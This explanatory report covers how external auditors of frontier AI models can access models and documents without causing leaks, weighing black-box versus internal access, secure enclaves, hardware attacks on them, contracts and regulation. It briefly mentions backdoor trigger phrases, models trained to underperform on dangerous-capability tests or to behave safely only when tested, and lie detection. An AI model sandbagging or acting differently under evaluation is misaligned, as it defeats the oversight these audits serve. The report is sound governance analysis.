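
An auditor can't leak a secret it never received. If a developer shows an auditor a document on a screen instead of emailing a copy, an intruder can't steal the document from the auditor's computers. But most limits on access also make the audit less reliable in some way, because the auditor can't check what it doesn't see.

### Three levels of access

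Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The framework divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts, reads the answers and gets only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds part of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and may let the auditor train the model further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings.

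A black-box tester holds few of the developer's secrets but can miss a lot. For example, somebody may have planted a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model misbehave. If the phrase is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who can only send prompts is unlikely to find it. An auditor with access to the model's internals can look there for signs of the backdoor. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

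Brundage and colleagues compare what auditors could detect at different levels of assurance. In a few weeks of testing through an API, auditors could find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, but they would have to take most of the company's statements on trust and would miss deliberate concealment. With several months and direct access to evidence, they could also detect cherry-picked results and safety rules that staff ignore. The paper's cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for the shallower audit and $1 million or more for the deeper one.

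The RUSI report also rates how much each kind of access contributes to seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering, bypassing of safety controls, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. The table shows the five that relate most directly to secrecy. A dash means the report gives no rating.

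| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and system prompts | – | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
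| Training data | – | High | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

A "high" rating means that this kind of access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. It doesn't mean the harm is likely. Like the list of risks, the ratings are expert judgement, not measured rates, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access auditors get, though the report says the views in it are not necessarily Google's.

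A dash in the ratings doesn't necessarily mean there is no risk. Tools and connections have no rating for stolen credentials, although that kind of access includes API keys and the report elsewhere lists stolen credentials among its risks. METR has lost an API key. The report also considers test data and results one of the least risky kinds of access overall, but rates them "high" for accidental exposure. That risk matters a lot to an auditor whose main secret is its test questions.

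### Working on the developer's premises

Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's site, because the developer keeps control of the weights and training data. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving auditors monitored devices. If METR's staff read a developer's documents only on such devices, an intruder in METR's systems wouldn't find them. The staff could still pass on what they remembered, and Jeffrey Wada leaked the names of KPMG's clients using only a phone.

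However, a developer that owns the machine can watch the auditor work. It can see which files the auditor opens, infer what the auditor suspects, and read any test questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests, which a developer's own laptop can't do. On-site work is therefore better suited to reading documents than to asking secret test questions.

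Tlaie and Farrell think compulsory on-site evaluation is not feasible for now, though voluntary visits are already possible. Governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves its network. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it at one megabit per second would take about 93 days, which gives the developer time to notice. A one-megabyte file of test questions would take eight seconds, so a speed limit does almost nothing to protect the questions.

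### Fewer people and shorter access

Companies discussing a merger sometimes use a "clean team", whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI audits. An auditor could, for example, have a separate team for each developer.

Suppose an auditor has 12 staff and four clients, and each person has a 0.5% chance a year of leaking the secrets of any one client they know about. If everyone knows all four clients' secrets, there are 48 ways for a leak to happen, and the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.995^48, or 21%. If only three people know each client's secrets, there are 12 ways, and the probability is 6%. The improvement disappears if all the files are on one server and an intruder gets in.

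Separate teams can't easily compare what they find. If one team tests a model and another examines the company's security, neither may realise that the most dangerous model is on the worst-protected server. A lead auditor who reads both teams' reports could spot this, but would then know more secrets than anyone else.

A clean team would not have stopped Brian Sweet, who was entitled to see the inspection plans he took to KPMG. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These would help protect secrets that lose value quickly, such as results on an unreleased model. But few people have the necessary expertise, and a long wait could leave auditors short of staff. The paper suggests that a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead. A cooling-off period would not stop former colleagues who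 stay behind from passing on documents, as happened at Goldman Sachs.

Access can expire automatically. The thief who stole METR's key used it for three weeks. A key that expired after seven days would have stopped working sooner, though the thief might have obtained the next one from the same server. Expiry can also hinder the audit, because an auditor who thinks of a new question a month later has to ask for access again, and the developer can refuse.

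Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control they list, including multi-factor authentication, to developers. Auditors also need technical controls of their own, because METR's key was on a researcher's personal cloud server, which no developer managed.

A contract can require the auditor to delete the developer's files, but deletion is hard for the auditor to prove, because showing that it erased one copy doesn't show that no others exist. The files are safer if they are always encrypted and the developer holds the key. When the developer destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups, though notes, screenshots and decrypted copies can still be read.

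Deletion also makes an audit harder to check, and Brundage and colleagues want audits documented well enough for someone else to reproduce them. As a compromise, the auditor can delete each file but keep its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if the contents change. If the developer produces the file again in a later dispute, the auditor can use the hash to check whether it is the same one.

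### How secret questions can meet a secret model

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. In principle it lets a tester put secret questions to a model without showing them to the developer, and without receiving the weights. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed this for benchmarks. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

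1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
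3. The machine calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the results. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. The developer and the tester each check the attestation. They compare the hashes with those of software they trust, and they include a fresh random number in the request so that nobody can reuse an old report.
5. Each side sends its secrets through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester sends the questions and any code for scoring the answers.
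6. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results. When it shuts down, the chip destroys the temporary key.

The developer's code may be secret, and hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. To prevent this, the enclave can restrict the hidden parts of the code to an approved list of basic functions that can't send data anywhere.

Hiding the questions helps keep scores accurate and makes it harder for a developer to conceal its model's risks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, or to behave safely only during the test.

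### What the trials showed

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial by the UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. But it used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a secret. According to Trask and colleagues, the sample contained only five rows.

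In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first trial with real secrets on both sides. The trial tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, then decrypted and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about harmful content.

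The trial shows that the procedure can work on a commercial model, but the protection was incomplete. Rewriting the model's code to use only open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code. AVERI knew about and accepted this limit. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the developer that wasn't supposed to see the questions. Many of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined. None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions, but a trial on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

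An enclave also limits the auditor because it runs only code that both sides have approved, so an auditor who sees something odd can't investigate immediately. Beers and Toner note that developers have so far been able to refuse any question. They also mention that a developer might swap the audited model for a different one, which the trials so far don't rule out. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure that enclaves slow calculations by less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the slowdown, and the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

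### Letting an AI model read the files

Auditors also need answers from a developer's records. An AI model running in an enclave could read the records in the auditor's place and answer a question both sides have agreed on, such as whether the developer trained on a certain customer's private data. If ordinary software limits the output to yes or no, each run can reveal at most one bit of information, even if the model misbehaves. A weekly check would reveal at most 52 bits a year, about as much as seven characters of text.

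The auditor would hold almost nothing worth stealing, but would also have little evidence to work from if the answer was wrong. If both sides could inspect the model, the developer could test wording on its own copy until it found some that fooled the model. If the model was closed, at least one side would have to trust software it couldn't examine. The model would also have access only to the records it was given. A human auditor with wider access would still have to visit occasionally to check that the right records were going in and to find out which new questions to ask.

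### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the traffic (SecurityWeek). The parts cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), and in some cases the researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory (Cybersecurity Help, *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*).

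Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a false attestation. A tester who checked the signature would find it valid and send the secret questions to an unprotected computer. The stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for its AI chips. The Gemini trial relied on the Intel and Nvidia technologies that the researchers had broken a year earlier.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan a fix, because its product isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Protection therefore depends on a locked building and a trustworthy operator. A remote hacker can't insert the device used in the attack, but someone working in the data centre can, so secret questions are safest in a data centre that the developer doesn't run.

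Other flaws don't require a device attached to the memory. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's enclaves that used only software, and a weakness Google found in 2025 in how AMD chips check updates to their internal code. Manufacturers can often fix these flaws, so testers should refuse to send anything to a machine with out-of-date software.

Even a flawed enclave protects the questions much better than an ordinary API does. To read them, the developer would have to get hold of a server and tamper with it, or exploit a flaw in its software. That makes accidental contamination much less likely. Most companies would hesitate to order a deliberate attack, and most employees would recognise it as wrong.

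### What does a security certificate prove?

A developer choosing an auditor may ask for proof of good security, commonly an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the organisation has identified its risks and has a working system for controlling them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. A SOC 2 report comes from an independent accounting firm. A Type 1 report covers the design of the organisation's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

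Neither measures how often an organisation leaks secrets. Both apply only to the systems within a stated scope, which might leave out a researcher's personal cloud server. A SOC 2 report must cover security, but confidentiality is optional, so a client should check that the report includes it.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the people who issue it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, in *Delve*, accused the startup Delve of faking this process for its customers. deepdelver alleged that Delve had in effect acted as the auditor and written assessments in advance. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain certificates, and in January it had told Inc. that it had more than 1,000 customers. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the number of allegedly near-identical SOC 2 reports at 493.

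Delve said in a statement on 4 April that it had been unable to comment earlier because of "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations". Infinity Compliance, citing the Economic Times, reports that Delve has parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed it. The allegations remain unproven.

A certificate is more useful to clients when careless organisations find it hard to get. Suppose 70% of AI auditors are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and half of the careless ones could get a certificate. An auditor with a certificate then has an 82% chance of being careful. If careless auditors could get one as easily as careful ones, the chance would stay at 70% and clients would learn nothing from the certificate. Clients can learn more by reading the whole SOC 2 report, confirming that the accounting firm is licensed, and asking the auditor to show that it would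 notice a staged theft.

### Contract terms that help to reveal breaches

Contracts can require auditors to log who opened or copied each file, and can set how long the logs must be kept. Ninety days is too short, since intruders who used BRICKSTORM went undetected for an average of 393 days. Two years would be a more sensible minimum. The requirement should also cover the auditor's hosting companies, because they may hold the only record of a download, as the OBR discovered.

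An auditor could alter its own logs after a breach. To make this detectable, it can send the client a hash of each day's log. The client learns nothing about the auditor's other work, but if anyone later changes the log, the hash will no longer match. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using a blockchain for tamper-proof records, though emailing the hash to the client each day would achieve much the same. Neither method can reveal an event that the auditor never logged.

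The duty to report should cover suspected breaches as well as confirmed ones. A clause limited to confirmed leaks might not have applied to METR's faulty transcript viewer.

The contract should also reduce what an auditor loses by reporting a breach. Suppose that reporting would cost the auditor $100,000 in lost work, and that the client has a 10% chance of finding out anyway. An auditor that cares only about money will keep quiet unless being caught hiding the breach would cost it more than $1 million. If the client promises not to end the contract over a breach that the auditor reports promptly, and the cost of reporting falls to $20,000, that threshold falls to $200,000. The client can also raise its chance of finding out, for example by planting canaries in its documents.

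Employees also need a way to report wrongdoing, since colleagues exposed both American schemes, at KPMG and Goldman Sachs. Tlaie and Farrell recommend training auditors with simulated breaches and giving them a clear route for reporting suspicions. They also warn that confidentiality clauses must not weaken whistleblower protection. A contract could go further by letting the auditor's staff contact the developer directly.

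Some faults are discovered long after the work has finished, as happened at Irregular. A commentary in SC Media proposes giving clients the right to ask which of their past tests used a set-up that later proved faulty. The evaluator would have to give the dates, identify the control that failed and say what evidence was still missing. To keep the burden reasonable, the right would apply only to faults in systems used in the client's own tests. The same right could cover files exposed in a leak.

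Auditors need similar rights against developers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. A developer can break that promise accidentally, as MiniMax did when it logged links from customers' prompts. If a developer discovers such a fault, the contract should require it to search its records and tell the auditor whether it stored any test questions.

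## Does the risk of a breach justify keeping evaluations from external auditors?

Technical safeguards and contract terms can't rule out a breach, so a developer still has to decide whether an audit is worth the risk. The dispute is over how much auditors should see and what they may publish, since hardly anyone wants to shut them out completely. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, finds such tests valuable in some circumstances.

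### The case for holding material back

The Forum favours giving auditors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting weights and training data. It also wants auditors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. A good argument for this caution is that each new holder gives a thief another target, and the thief can choose the one with the worst security. A small nonprofit is unlikely to match the security budget of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

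Some documents would help attackers directly. The Forum warns that a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help people get round them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) adds that reviewers may learn about a developer's suppliers, security systems and internal procedures, which an attacker could use to find weak points. It also points out that stolen weights could damage national security as well as the developer's business.

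According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. The fear is reasonable, since Brian Sweet took inspection plans to KPMG when he changed jobs.

The evidence from other industries is weaker than the argument. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. They don't say how many of these involved auditors or how many companies the study covered.

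Their main example is also doubtful. They write that an Amazon insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. American prosecutors gave a different account of the 2019 theft, in which no reviewer betrayed a client. They said a former Amazon engineer, who had left the company in 2016, found the weakness with a scanning program she had written. A jury convicted her in 2022.

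### The case for deep access

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers can't earn trust just by publishing information, because many of the relevant details should stay confidential and only experts can interpret them. An independent party therefore has to read the details in private and publish its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The cases of KPMG and PwC show that such professionals sometimes abuse their access, but a company that refused to show its accounts to any auditor would find few investors.

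Testing a finished model may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test just before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. To find such problems, an auditor would have to examine training and the company's own use of its models.

The investigation of that attack shows how limited access can hinder auditors. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Reuters adds that the researchers received more complete transcripts only on the last of three visits, after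 pointing out gaps. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have based their report on incomplete records.

An audit can make a breach less likely, because reviewers may spot security faults and employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Homewood and colleagues think the security benefits may outweigh the security risks, though they have no measurements of either.

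Both sides have something to gain. The Forum's members are the companies that auditors would inspect, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if audits became common.

### Can more data make up for less access?

If auditors could reach the same conclusions from a model's answers alone, developers could keep everything else secret. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this with automated auditors, each a small neural network trained for one task. They varied how much of the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was.

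A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and an auditor with enough access can read the numbers they produce.

Seeing inside the model mattered least when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. For the larger auditors, raising the number of queries from four to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can see without looking inside the model.

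The result was very different in a task where the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor's score was how often it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to about 0.69.

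The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. For this kind of audit, a developer could usually reveal one layer and withhold the rest without lowering the auditors' scores much.

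These auditors were much worse at recognising new kinds of lie. Even with full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they had trained on to 0.67 on others. The first two tasks also used tiny models, and none of the three involved internal documents, which the current dispute is mainly about.

### Would a government auditor be safer?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audits in nine settings, including aircraft safety, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and a few companies dominated the industry.

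They recommend a similar division for AI. Government bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the critical tests that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could check companies' governance and security, and run tests that use only the model's answers. A country with an AI industry as large as America's might need hundreds of public auditors.

Auditors would be more independent if developers neither chose nor paid them, but it is less clear that they would keep secrets better. Governments can demand security clearances, but Stein and colleagues didn't measure leaks in their study, and they acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how well any of the audit systems worked. The leakers in the KPMG and Goldman Sachs cases worked for official supervisors and had strict duties of secrecy.

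Companies may also hesitate to give secrets to a government whose terms they can't read. In August 2026 the Trump administration told a few technology firms at a meeting that it wouldn't publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of AI models, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. People in the industry worried that firms that weren't at the meeting would not take part because they knew too little about the framework.

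### Do developers keep secrets better themselves?

Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about how often auditors leak, and there is too little public evidence to settle it. But a developer that shares a document still has to protect its own copy, so the relevant risk is the amount the auditor adds.

Suppose the developer has a 10% chance a year of leaking the document and the auditor has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, sharing the document raises the total risk from 10% to 11.8%, or 1 − (0.90 × 0.98). If the developer's own risk is only 0.1%, sharing raises the total to 2.1%, about 21 times as much. The argument against sharing is therefore more convincing from a developer with excellent security than from one that has left its own plans in a publicly accessible database.

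When the auditor writes the evaluation questions, the developer is the outside party that could leak them, so the risk of a breach is a reason for the auditor to be careful about what it sends the developer.

The two sides may disagree about whether a breach has happened. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were accused of sharing confidential information. They allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), one of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, denies sharing any company secrets. OpenAI said the three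 had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns, but it gave no details.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The dismissals may still affect audits, because employees who fear for their jobs will be careful about what they tell an auditor. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three researchers warned of such an effect on their former colleagues.

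### Which losses can the owner repair?

| Material | Main harm from a leak | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Misleadingly high scores | Write new questions and test current models again |
| Unpublished results | Early news for rivals and investors | Little, but the secret usually expires when the model is released |
| Security documents | Help for attackers | Fix the weaknesses and change passwords and keys |
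| Training methods | Rivals save time and money | Nothing, though methods go out of date |
| Weights | Others can run the model without its safeguards | Nothing |

Replacing test questions is expensive but possible. If 300 questions cost $2,000 each to write and check, a new set costs $600,000. Scores on the new set won't be comparable with old scores until the tester has run earlier models on it, and developers may have withdrawn some of those models. The tester also has to know that the questions leaked, unless it replaces them on a regular schedule. If it replaces the oldest quarter every three months, an unnoticed leak can't affect scores for more than a year, because no question is used for longer than that.

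A leaked score soon loses its importance, but a transcript of a dangerous answer may not. Stein and colleagues warn that tests which find a model's flaws can reveal ways to misuse it for cyberattacks or weapons. The developer can block a leaked way around a model's safeguards, but working instructions for a weapon remain usable once they leak. Transcripts containing such instructions therefore need protection closer to that given to the model's weights.

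Internal documents are the hardest case because they vary so much. A record of a safety incident may reveal both how the developer trains its models and how its controls failed. A person familiar with past dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A leak might also embarrass the company, but that is a poor reason to keep an auditor from reading about a real failure.

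A breach would do the most harm if it exposed a model's weights, but this harm is also the easiest to avoid, because an auditor can usually run its tests on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to withhold copies of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse audits.

### When is an audit worth the risk?

The expected loss from a breach is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a developer shares material with five auditors for three years, and each auditor has a 2% chance of a breach each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%.

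Suppose the auditors together find two serious faults that the developer would have missed, that catching each one early saves $10 million, and that the audits cost $5 million. The audits are then worth a net $15 million before allowing for breaches. The table gives the expected loss if a breach costs $1 million for test questions, $30 million for internal documents and $1 billion for weights. All of these figures are invented.

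| Yearly chance of a breach per auditor | Chance of at least one in three years | Expected loss: test questions | Expected loss: internal documents | Expected loss: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | $0.03 million | $0.9 million | $30 million |
| 2% | 26% | $0.26 million | $7.8 million | $261 million |
| 20% | 96% | $0.96 million | $29 million | $965 million |

At all three breach rates, sharing test questions is worthwhile and handing over weights is a mistake. Only the decision on internal documents depends on the rate. That decision changes at about 4.5% a year, where the expected loss reaches $15 million. The developer needs only enough evidence to judge whether the rate is above or below that threshold.

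The decision depends as much on what the audits find as on the breach rate. If they uncover one serious fault instead of two, their net value falls to $5 million and sharing internal documents is no longer worthwhile at the 2% rate. Nobody has good figures for how many faults an AI audit finds that the developer would have missed.

The same method can help a developer decide how many auditors to use. With four auditors, the chance of a breach over three years is 21.5%. A fifth auditor raises that chance by 4.6 percentage points and adds about $1.4 million to the expected loss for internal documents. It is worth including only if it is likely to find enough that the other four would miss to justify its fee and the added expected loss.

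The developer's costs and benefits can differ from the public's. If the developer received only a tenth of the $20 million in savings, the audits would bring it $2 million and cost $5 million. It would refuse them even if the auditors never leaked anything, although society would gain. This is a good argument for requiring some audits by law. But outsiders could also suffer much of the harm from stolen weights, so a developer might be too willing to share them.

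### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but the Act itself doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to help. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and source code.

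The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models for serious risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. When outside evaluators test a released model under the Code, the developer also promises not to train on their questions or the model's answers without permission. An evaluator that a developer hires will usually have its own contractual duty of secrecy.

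California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to commission an audit, and it lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger SB 53's reporting rules, which cover a narrow set of incidents such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They list another Californian law, SB 1119, among recent laws that require audits or related assessments, but that law, which the governor approved in September 2026, deals with the safety of children using companion chatbots.

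The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set audit requirements for leading AI companies across the United States. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal.

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation. According to Reuters, the agreement does not specify how evaluators should carry out the reviews.

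### What developers have promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have made promises about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said that what Faculty could see and how it would report were still undecided.

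Two people with knowledge of the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings, and protection from retaliation.

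On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for signs that models work against their developers' controls |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
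| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the conditions of their pilots. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't demand that it remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal weakens its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

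These are sensible terms for internal documents because they protect the secret while readers still learn that something is missing. METR used a similar approach with four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), telling readers that, except where noted, nothing important to the report's conclusions had been removed.

The agreements still give evaluators less access than employees have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and can choose which employees Apollo interviews. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet Altman's pledge, and thinks Goodfire's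 role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

Evaluators may also withhold more than a contract requires. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but acknowledged that while writing and editing the report, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

Reuters reports that the companies have discussed two further safeguards against leaks. Developers' employees might watch embedded evaluators at work, which would make it harder to copy files but could also discourage staff from speaking frankly. Evaluators embedded at one developer might also have to stay away from other developers until they finish. This would limit leaks between rivals but could rule out embedded studies that compare several developers at the same time.
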